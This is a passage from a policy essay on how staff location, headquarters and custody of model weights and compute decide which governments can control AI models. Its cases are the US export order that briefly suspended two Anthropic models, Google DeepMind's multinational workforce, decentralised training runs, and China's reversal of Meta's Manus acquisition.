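US chip rules mostly depend on where a customer has its headquarters. Another part of US export law depends on the citizenship or permanent residence of staff rather than where they work. In June 2026 the US government used that part of the law to restrict two of Anthropic's most capable models. For up to 18 days, some of Anthropic's employees in the United States were under the same ban as its customers abroad.

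### Citizenship and place of work

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, US export regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a US permanent resident.

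Under US export law, an American company that shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in San Francisco on a work visa has exported the code to China. If the engineer has since become a Canadian citizen, the export is to Canada, and if she has a green card as a permanent resident, there is no export. Workforce data would put her in the United States in all three cases.

Some American export rules depend on a person's location rather than nationality. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) describes limits on what a "U.S. person" may do for advanced chip factories in China, and these limits treat anyone in the United States as a U.S. person. They therefore cover the Chinese engineer on a work visa, who is a foreign person under the rule based on nationality.

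Deemed export rules make most sense for know-how, which people take with them when they go home. BIS has answered that a foreign person who lawfully received technology before the October 2022 chip rules did not need a new licence for it, since that person would still have the knowledge. Weights are different because nobody can memorise trillions of numbers. An engineer who loses her credentials loses access to the weights unless she has already copied them. An American engineer could take a copy to Beijing as easily as a Chinese engineer could. An employee's nationality may still be some evidence of which foreign government could pressure her, for instance if she has family in that country, but it does not show whether she has access to the weights.

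### The order to Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Fable had extra safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos lacked some of these and had a more limited release. On 12 June 2026, days after they came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter whose main requirement was a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter expressly included deemed exports. The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg did four days later. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the main requirement.

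Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) refers to "non-citizen employees", which is slightly too broad because permanent residents are not foreign persons. The letter also restricted exports to any destination, though most accounts described the order as a ban on foreigners. If giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it, the order also covered an American customer in London.

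Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and disabled both models for every customer that night, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice. This is easy to believe because many businesses had built the models into their own software, which sends requests automatically (National Law Review, 2026). Anthropic might therefore know which business was paying for a request but not the nationality of the employee who caused it.

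The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon found it. Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor, already known software flaws that publicly available models could also find.

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick relaxed the restrictions on Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to its own foreign employees, to organisations on an attached list, or to those organisations' foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the listed organisations as major American firms and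 government agencies. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models, and began restoring access the next day. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, published in July, says that Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions. That may reflect Anthropic's own policy, since the company had limited the release of Mythos before the order.

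### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department normally controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to everyone who exports it. An "is-informed" letter is a private notice that one company now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It often follows them with public restrictions. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

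The June letter cited two legal provisions. One allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to help with cyberattacks gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But that worry doesn't obviously justify barring civilians in Canada from using Fable. The best defence is probably that Chinese and Russian users could easily have evaded a ban limited to them by using an account in another country. BIS used a similar argument in January 2025, when it required licences worldwide for advanced chips and weights, partly to prevent their diversion.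 However, BIS doesn't seem to have made this argument in the June letter, and Harvard Law Review notes that BIS did not say there which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The secrecy also made the decision hard to check. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked the department what evidence it had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

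### Does using a model count as exporting it?

The order could cover customers only if using a model over a network counts as exporting it. Customers send Anthropic prompts and receive answers, but never receive the weights. As with rented chips, earlier BIS advice suggests that this use is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have long taken to mean that remote access to software is not in itself an export. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS also distinguished in 2016 between a release of technology and potential access to it, because potential access doesn't reveal anything.

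Harvard Law Review expects the government to reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. It would be odd to treat access to a model as an export because the model can be laboriously copied, when the rule doesn't treat access to ordinary software that way.

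The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. That seems right for a few answers, such as detailed instructions for building a restricted device. But the argument can't easily support a ban on using Fable to write a cover letter, and the order restricted the models rather than particular answers.

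Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, an argument the Harvard Law Review finds plausible. By Anthropic's account, Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people. But this is hard to reconcile with the argument about remote access. If using a model does not release it, then letting millions of people use it arguably does not disseminate it either.

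The case against treating use as export is stronger than the case for it. The order was easier to justify for foreign employees who handled the weights because, according to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. Even if access is a release, it is unclear whether a provision about military intelligence justified restricting employees in San Francisco.

Whatever the law says, having a model's weights gives someone very different power from having access to the model. Anthropic could end its customers' access in an evening because the weights were on machines it could control. It could not have cut off anyone who had a copy of the weights. BIS has also noted that possessing the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

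### The abandoned control on weights

BIS created a control on model weights, numbered 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule seventeen months before the letter to Anthropic. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the model was no more capable than the best published one. Companies needed a licence to export such weights anywhere, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the destination was on a list of 18 allies and partners. Some exports to companies from those countries needed no licence if the recipient met security requirements.

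The control also applied to weights produced abroad, if the data centre used advanced chips subject to US export rules. If engineers in Shanghai had trained a sufficiently large model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, sending the weights to China would have required an American licence, even with no American company or employee involved. BIS claimed authority over the weights because of the chips used to train them, regardless of where the staff were.

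BIS left customers' access unchanged, writing that it was imposing no new restrictions on user applications or on the interfaces through which other software uses a model. It argued that controlling the location of weights and large chip clusters would let people around the world keep using the models. The June 2026 order, by contrast, cut off use worldwide.

BIS also exempted most foreign employees. The new licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in the United States or one of the 18 other places. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the exemption as covering "permanent regular employees", so a contractor might not have qualified. The exemption depended on the employer's headquarters rather than the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen could have worked with the weights at an American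 laboratory in San Francisco without a licence, but the exemption would not have applied if the same person had worked in the same city for an Indian company with no qualifying parent.

An Iranian citizen at the American laboratory would probably still have needed a licence, because 4E091 was also subject to anti-terrorism controls for Iran, North Korea and Syria. In its answers about the October 2022 chip rules, BIS said that anti-terrorism controls still applied to deemed exports when the main controls did not. The table compares how the measures applied to someone in the United States on a work visa.

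| Measure | Licence needed for a Chinese citizen? | Licence needed for an Iranian citizen? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rules, for chip technology | No | Yes |
| 4E091, for weights at an American laboratory | No | Probably |
| Letter of 12 June 2026, for Anthropic staff | Yes | Yes |
| Letter of 26 June 2026, for Anthropic staff | Only for Fable 5 | Only for Fable 5 |

No company ever had to comply with 4E091, because BIS gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule two days before the compliance date, which was 15 May 2025 according to GAO. BIS had only announced a plan to rescind the rule at that point, as Mondaq makes clear, although some accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, say that it rescinded the rule then. The repeal came in November 2026.

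The control was therefore still formally in place when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. BIS could have tried to revive it, but that would not have affected customers and would have left most of Anthropic's foreign employees free to work with the weights.

The repeal does not prevent the government from sending another is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead publish the technical features that make a model a concern and control any model that has them. Developers would then at least know in advance which models might need a licence.

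### What the order shows about staff location

The June order shows that a state can affect the use of a model worldwide through a company on its territory. The US government sent one letter to an American company, and about seven hours later Fortune had reported that both models were off. The government did not need to enter a foreign data centre or persuade another government to help. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

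In this case, legal compulsion worked through operational control, two of the four kinds of control distinguished at the beginning. It may have helped that employees were within reach of American law, so the case gives some support to using staff location as evidence of which state can restrict a model. It is much weaker evidence about control over compute, because the licence requirement covered two models and Anthropic could presumably have gone on using its chips to train others.

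The order also shows that living in a country does not guarantee an employee access to a model made there. Suppose a company's staff all work in California, and ten of them can open the weights, including four foreign persons. An order like the June one would reduce the group with lawful access from ten to six, but an analyst looking only at location would still count the workforce as 100% American. If both people authorised to approve transfers were among the four who lost access, nobody could lawfully move the weights until the company appointed someone else.

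A nationality rule can also make staff leave. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. There is little evidence that this happened within 18 days, but a lasting ban might well have that effect. The United States would then have tighter legal control over existing weights but less of the know-how needed to train new models.

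The later changes suggest that the government did not consider Anthropic's foreign staff a serious danger in themselves. When it relaxed the order on 26 June, it exempted all of them from the restrictions on Mythos, along with the foreign employees of every organisation on its list. It was again classifying people by employer, much as 4E091 did.

One short-lived order is limited evidence. It was the first known American export control on a particular leading AI model, and Anthropic complied at once. Nobody knows what would have happened if the company had refused or had already sent copies of the weights abroad. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's powers, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. The shutdown also does not show that the government could have obtained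 the weights or had every copy deleted. Anthropic kept the weights throughout and did not say in its statement what it did about foreign employees who could already open the file.

The case also cannot show whether staff location or headquarters mattered more, because both were in the United States. The government might have succeeded just as quickly if most of Anthropic's engineers had worked in London, as long as its managers were in California and willing to obey. An order to a company with a foreign parent and only a small American office would be a more informative test.

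## What does staff location show when a laboratory works from several countries?

Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind has much of its staff outside its parent company's home country. It began in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, an AI laboratory in California.

### Where Google DeepMind's staff are

DeepMind may have most of its staff outside Britain, although people think of it as a British laboratory. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* gives 4,013 people worldwide in March 2026, while TrueUp, a jobs site, gives 7,000. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the London office at 1,200, which would be 30% of the lower total or 17% of the higher one. London's share could be larger, because the 1,200 are the people a proposed union would represent and may not include managers. Recent hiring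 leans towards the United States, which has 31 of the 49 vacancies on TrueUp's list, compared with 13 in London.

Revelio Labs assigns 4,013 people to DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company. But DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, directly employ its workforce. They charged DeepMind £1,011.9 million that year for staff and related costs. The mistake matters for corporate control because another part of Alphabet formally has the power to dismiss the London researchers. It does not affect which city anyone is recorded in.

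The British company works as a contractor for the rest of the group, and its £1,325 million of turnover came from research and development. It is much like Company B in the OECD's example, which does the research while another company controls the risk. Its one share belongs to a British holding company, and its ultimate parent is Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, who ran the laboratory in 2024, was not one of the company's two directors that year. Managers brief Alphabet's board on research collaborations and compliance, and the company's own directors see the same information.

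### Who owns the compute?

Google DeepMind tells job applicants that it trains its models on Google's infrastructure, which uses chips that Google designs. The British company's accounts are consistent with this. Its IT equipment originally cost only £709,000 and has since depreciated to nil.

The company's energy use is more informative. The company reports using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024 across all the operations it controls, an average of about 840 kilowatts. Ten thousand H100s would need roughly 14,000 kilowatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling. The company therefore cannot have run a large training cluster itself, though its staff could have used any number of Google's chips over a network.

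It may once have paid for some of that use. Its non-staff administrative costs fell from about £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024, mainly because the group charged it less. The accounts do not show which charges fell. Compute is an obvious possibility, but so are other services.

Google owns the compute, but it is much less clear where it trains Gemini, its main family of models. In 2023 it disclosed that it had trained the largest version of the first Gemini in several data centres, but it did not name them. Staff location is little help, because an engineer in London can start a training run at a data centre in Iowa as easily as at the one Google opened in Hertfordshire in 2025.

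### A failed bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to gain more autonomy from Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the negotiations. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. The founders reportedly argued that no single company should control powerful AI, and Google answered that independence made little sense given how much it had invested. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, leaving an ethics board of mostly Google executives to review DeepMind's work.

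Most of the laboratory's researchers were presumably in London at the time, but their location did not affect the outcome. Even if the founders had won, they would still have needed chips, most likely from Google. A separate legal structure could have put corporate control over the weights in London while leaving the compute with Google.

In August 2026 operational leadership moved to California as well. Hassabis became chairman of the laboratory and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its daily management. Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View and answers directly to Google's chief executive, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). The head of an important coding project also moved from Britain to California. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, a Bloomberg report in The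 Straits Times, says that having researchers on two continents had complicated decisions since the merger. Google said London remained an important hub, and Hassabis is staying there.

Based on Revelio Labs' total, moving those two managers changed the laboratory's headcount by country by about 0.05%. Even a careful count of technical staff could have missed Kavukcuoglu's move. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dataset of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, which the data firm Zeki compiled from public information. The dataset excludes managers and executives. This is sensible for studying where know-how goes, since a fairly small group of researchers and engineers can train leading models, but it removes the people whose location is the best evidence of who gives the orders.

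### What could Britain do?

If an engineer in London has permission to copy Gemini's weights, a British court with a suitable legal basis could order the engineer to preserve or produce them. It is not publicly known whether anyone in London has that permission, and a colleague in California could withdraw it as soon as Google learned of the order. An order to stop a training run would work only if someone in London could stop it and nobody abroad could restart it.

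Ministers can also use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to block or attach conditions to deals that give someone control of a British company or certain sensitive assets, which can include source code and algorithms. In 2022 they used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could probably review a sale of DeepMind's British company, but they could not undo Google's purchase of it, because the Act does not cover deals completed before 12 November 2020. Blocking a transfer of weights from London would achieve little if the weights were already on Google's servers in the United States, as they may well be from the first day of training.

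Britain has less power to inspect models than its expertise might suggest. Its AI Security Institute tests some of Google's models, but under voluntary agreements. Officials with a warrant could search Google's London offices, where they might find laptops and documents but probably not a training cluster. They could also enter any data centre in Britain or cut its power. They could not switch off chips abroad, delete copies of the weights held overseas, or make Google's American managers train a different model.

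Staff may have some power of their own. In May 2026, 98% of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted wanted the company to recognise the union, partly because they objected to military uses of Google's AI. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) quotes an employee saying that members would discuss a research strike, or stopping work on improvements to Gemini. On 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot, whose result would legally bind the company (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)).

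Some organisers also want staff to be able to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, so Google might not have to negotiate over who may use Gemini. A strike could still delay the next model, but staff in California would keep access to the existing weights and all of Google's chips.

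Google DeepMind's large London workforce is good evidence that Britain has know-how and some people it can compel, but it is poor evidence that Britain controls the weights and almost no evidence about who controls the compute.

### An Abu Dhabi institute with three sites

The Institute of Foundation Models belongs to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the government of Abu Dhabi founded and funds, and it has sites in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley. An analyst who counted sites, as CSET did with corporate laboratories, would place two-thirds of the institute outside the United Arab Emirates, even though its funding and parent university are both in Abu Dhabi.

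The institute's main models, called K2, are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models. They include K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from September 2025, and K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from that December. The developers published the weights of both models, along with K2-V2's training data and intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can therefore study K2-V2's training in far more detail than Gemini's.

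The country where the institute trained them is not well established. An earlier MBZUAI project shows why the university's address is a bad guide to where training happens. In 2023 the university helped develop Jais, an Arabic-English model, with Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. They trained it on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer in Santa Clara, California, that the American chip company Cerebras had built with G42 and operated under American law. Abu Dhabi paid for much of the work, but American officials could have physically gone to the site of the supercomputer.

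The Silicon Valley site doesn't show that the K2 chips were in California, since the people there can use machines anywhere. Because the institute has sites in three countries, three governments have legal authority over some of its researchers. France could order someone in Paris to hand over an unpublished checkpoint, if French law allowed it and that person had access. Once the institute publishes the weights, anyone can download them, including the French government.

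### How offices divide the work

A laboratory's offices usually work on the same models rather than each building its own. Researchers test designs on small models, data teams collect and clean the text, a training operations team runs the main training run, and a security team decides who can access which files. Each of these teams can be in a different country.

Suppose a laboratory has 300 staff, all in four offices.

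| Office | Work | Staff | Power over the main run and its weights |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Madrid | Research | 200 | Can propose changes; cannot export weights |
| Nairobi | Data | 85 | Can withhold new data; cannot export weights |
| Seoul | Training operations | 12 | Can start, stop and restart the run; can copy checkpoints |
| Dublin | Security | 3 | Can grant or revoke everyone's access, including Seoul's |

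Madrid has two-thirds of the staff, but the main run would probably continue if they all stayed home for a week, because the researchers have already chosen the design and the data are on the machines. Losing the Madrid staff would hurt the next model much more than the current one.

The 12 people in Seoul can stop the run in seconds, but their absence would matter less. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Only three needed significant manual intervention, so a well-automated run might continue for a couple of weeks without its operations team. The team's power comes mainly from its credentials, and a government that could compel two or three of its members could do more to the current model than a government with authority over all 200 researchers.

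The Dublin office has 1% of the staff but arguably the most control over the weights, since it can lock the Seoul office out of them. Dublin may not be able to train models itself, so the laboratory's control over compute and its control over weights are partly in different countries.

Laboratories may spread this access across countries to keep training runs reliable. In winter, midday in Abu Dhabi is midnight in California, so a laboratory with operations staff in both places can watch a run around the clock without night shifts. But limiting access to a few people in one office is more secure. For an outside analyst, job advertisements that mention on-call duty for training clusters are better evidence of which approach a laboratory has chosen than the size of an office.

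### Training at sites with different owners

So far one organisation has been in charge of each training run. It is also possible to train a model on machines that are in several countries and belong to unrelated people. The main obstacle is that an internet connection is too slow for ordinary training, in which the chips compare results after every step and a step may take only seconds.

The usual solution is to synchronise less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind published an influential version, DiLoCo, in 2023. Every site starts with the same full copy of the weights and trains it on different data for many steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights and use the result to update a shared copy, which every site uses to start the next round. Suppose one weight begins at 0.50 and three sites end the round with 0.56, 0.53 and 0.50. The average change is +0.03, so the simplest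 update makes the new shared value 0.53. DiLoCo also scales the average change and carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (pieces of text) in 42 days. At its largest, the run used 112 H100 chips, in 14 groups of eight, across five countries and three continents. Thirty contributors supplied hardware, joining and leaving during the run. The machines worked independently for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, then took one to seven minutes to synchronise. Synchronising only once every 100 steps, and compressing each number sent from four bytes to one, cut traffic to about a 400th of what ordinary training would have needed.

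INTELLECT-1 is now a small and fairly old example. The largest comparable run appears to be Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the biggest of its kind, though a larger one may have followed. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times INTELLECT-1's total but only about a 200th of a 10²⁶-operation run. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so nobody decided in advance which countries it would run in.

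A single contributor can't stop a run like INTELLECT-1. If police in one of its five countries had seized the machines there, the other sites could have continued more slowly. Prime Intellect, which coordinated the run, could have stopped it, and the American government could probably have forced it to. But the other contributors had the weights and could in principle have agreed to continue without Prime Intellect. The United States can count linked data centres together for export licensing, but the run's 112 H100s have only about 15% of the computing power at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply.

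Custody of the weights is even more dispersed, because each site must hold the whole model to train it. At two bytes per parameter, INTELLECT-1's weights take up about 20 gigabytes and Covenant-72B's about 144. A contributor with full access to its own machine could have copied the weights at any synchronisation. Some developers, including Pluralis Research, are working on designs that split the model among participants so that none ever has all of it.

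| Arrangement | Who can stop the whole run? | Who has the full weights during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Several sites, one owner | The owner | The owner |
| Separate owners, each with a full copy | The coordinator, unless the others continue without it | Every site |
| Separate owners, each with part of the model | Anyone whose part has no backup | Ideally, no single participant |

Staff location is a poor proxy for control in both arrangements with separate owners. If the coordinator's employees are all in San Francisco, their location is reasonable evidence of who designed the model and wrote the software. It does not show which countries have the chips, and if every site has a full copy of the weights, it leaves out most of the people who could keep one.

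These runs are small, which limits how much this matters today. A company training a leading model still needs far more chips than volunteers have offered, and can get them more easily from one or two large providers.

### What publishing the weights changes

INTELLECT-1's contributors had little reason to steal the weights, since Prime Intellect published them at the end. Publication ends exclusive control, the power to decide who may use a model. As with Kimi K3, the developer cannot recall other people's copies, and a government could not do so even by compelling all of the developer's employees.

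The institute built K2 Think on Qwen2.5-32B, whose weights Alibaba had published. Alibaba's engineers were mostly in China, but neither they nor the Chinese government could have withdrawn the copy in Abu Dhabi. The institute built the next version on its own model, K2-V2. That made it less dependent on Alibaba for future improvements, though it could have kept using Qwen2.5 without Alibaba's cooperation.

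A court can order a website to remove published weights, which may reduce how many people use the model, but the order does not affect copies stored in countries that ignore it.

The people who decide whether to publish a model's weights have exclusive control over them only until publication. Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of Gemini, so two models from the same laboratory, with staff in the same offices, can differ in who controls them. An analyst should check whether the weights are public before looking at where anyone works.

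## Can a company change jurisdiction by moving its people?

Google DeepMind still has a large office in the country where it began. Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision), tried to leave China altogether. It moved from Beijing to Singapore in mid-2025 and announced its sale to Meta that December. According to Manus, all of its staff were outside China at that point. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale, and they did.

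### From Beijing to Singapore

In an article for the legal publisher Chambers, a Chinese disputes lawyer traces the company's history to April 2022 and a Beijing company, Butterfly Effect Technology, whose engineers reportedly built the first version of Manus. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., dates from around 2023 and is the legal entity that develops and operates the product. A Cayman Islands holding company may sit above it, but the lawyer could not verify this. Manus therefore had a Singaporean legal entity about two years before most of its people left Beijing.

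The founders reportedly moved in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. In June one of them, Zhang Tao, said publicly that the headquarters was in Singapore. In July the company confirmed that it had restructured its team, according to Yicai Global's *Developer of Viral AI Agent Manus Restructures Teams, Cites Efficiency Push*, which gives no official staff numbers. Zhang (2025) wrote on the news site TMTPost that more than 40 core technical staff had moved to Singapore, that layoffs had begun, and that the headcount in China was about 120.

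It is unclear whether the 120 employees in China included the 40 who moved. City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* and Asia Times both assume that they did, which would mean that about a third of the Chinese team moved and about 80 people lost their jobs. If the 120 were those still in China after the 40 had left, only a quarter moved. Neither version fits well with press reports, repeated in the Chambers article, that most of the China-based employees relocated.

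By December 2025, Manus said it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced it was joining Meta. Meta said Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership (Associated Press, *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’*, 2025) and would shut down its operations in China (Fortune, 2026). The companies never disclosed the price, but most reports put it at around $2 billion.

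At that point, an analyst using either staff location or the US headquarters test would have ruled out China. The headquarters test would have classified Manus as Singaporean before the sale and American after it.

### The order to undo the sale

On 8 January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the acquisition complied with the laws on export control, technology trade and overseas investment (Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026)). On 27 April a different office prohibited the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project" and ordered the parties to cancel the deal. That office reviews foreign investment for national security and is part of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency.

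The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. The companies had already completed the acquisition, though some accounts call it "proposed". The law firm O'Melveny dates the completion to December 2025, while The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* dates it to early 2026. The Decoder also cites a Financial Times interview with someone briefed on the thinking behind the order, who thought it was mostly a warning because completed deals are hard to unwind.

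That person underestimated the order. By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee (2026), *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, bought the start-up back for $2 billion, and it resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September (Caixin (2026), *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*). Singapore did not try to protect the sale. According to a Caixin headline, its position was that nobody had broken Singaporean law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

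Manus has since begun to return to China. In September it advertised 11 positions and said it was assembling a team to build products for the Chinese market, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. In October, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) reported $500 million in new funding. Manus may soon have staff in China again, but China had already shown its power over the company when it had no staff there.

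### Which links did China rely on?

The order gave no reasons, so outsiders have to infer them from its wording, the law and comments in state media. O'Melveny thinks the NDRC wrote "project" instead of naming a company to show that it was looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. The Chambers article describes this reading as plausible, but notes that the order does not specify which companies, technology, data or people the project includes.

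The law the NDRC applied covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". It requires a security review of investments in key technologies that would give the foreign investor actual control. According to the Chambers article's reconstruction, China's territorial claim came from research Manus had done in Beijing, and Meta's purchase of the Singapore company, which prompted the review, counted as an indirect investment in the same project.

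Commentators close to the government emphasise the same history. Asia Times reports that Zhu Youping, a researcher at an NDRC research centre, said regulators looked at the origin of the technology, the source of the data and the "ownership of talent". A China Central Television commentary, translated in Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*, also stresses that Chinese engineers did the early research in China. These comments probably reflect official thinking, but they are not the government's stated reasons.

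TechNode (2026) reported in April that Manus also still had two active affiliates in Beijing. They were plainly within the government's territory, which made them a possible basis for its claim. But a lawyer in the television commentary focused on what had left China, arguing that Manus had moved everything important abroad and left only a remnant behind. By that reasoning, closing the Beijing affiliates would not have helped Manus, and moving more of the team to Singapore might have made matters worse.

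The founders' nationality seems to have mattered less as a legal ground. Commentators often mention that the team was Chinese, but the investment rules they cite depend on the business and who would control it, whereas the American deemed-export rules depend on a person's nationality. Nationality may still have made the founders easier to pressure.

It is doubtful whether Manus broke export-control law. TechNode says core AI algorithms are restricted technology, but the Chambers article points out that the relevant entry in China's export catalogue is narrower. For speech recognition and AI interaction interfaces, for example, it covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. The Ministry of Commerce said it would look into export control but has not announced a finding.

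### How China could enforce the order

China needed access to someone who could undo the deal, and it may have had access to the founders. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the NDRC had summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing, questioned them and told them not to leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this to three unnamed people and notes that both men were based in Singapore. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal ban. The Ministry of Commerce said it was not aware of the matter. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) states as fact that Beijing barred Xiao from leaving, but adds no conclusive evidence.

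If the reports are right, two people who would have been counted as Singapore staff in any headcount came within China's power by attending a meeting. Their reasons for going are unknown. They may have hoped to save the deal, or they may have been worried about relatives or property in China.

China also had leverage over Meta. Meta's apps are blocked in China, but the Commission reports that Chinese advertisers brought Meta $18 billion in revenue in 2024, about nine times the reported price of Manus. The Commission also mentions possible penalties and criminal charges if Meta refused to comply. Meta has not explained why it complied, but giving up a $2 billion start-up to protect that much revenue would have been an easy decision. If protecting revenue was the main reason, the location of Manus's staff had little to do with the outcome.

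### An agent that runs on other companies' models

Manus is a weak test of who controls model weights because it does not make the large models it depends on. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, says Manus runs on Western models. Ji said in March 2025 that it used Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen that Manus had fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes). Manus may therefore have some weights of its own, but Anthropic holds Claude's weights, and anyone can download the original Qwen models.

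Manus deliberately chose to use outside models rather than train its own. TechNode (2025) summarises a blog post in which Ji recalls that GPT-3 and another outside model had overtaken the models his previous start-up had built. At Manus he preferred to improve how the agent manages the information it gives to a model. The company's main assets were therefore its code, its user data and its engineers' know-how, which helps explain the Chinese commentators' interest in talent.

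China's order changed who owned those assets. As far as anyone has reported, it did not give the Chinese government the code or any weights, and it did not recover whatever Meta's engineers had learned from Manus. The Commission notes that Manus's engineers may also have learned from Meta. A company with a valuable unpublished model would be a harder case, because a buyer could keep a copy of the weights after returning the shares.

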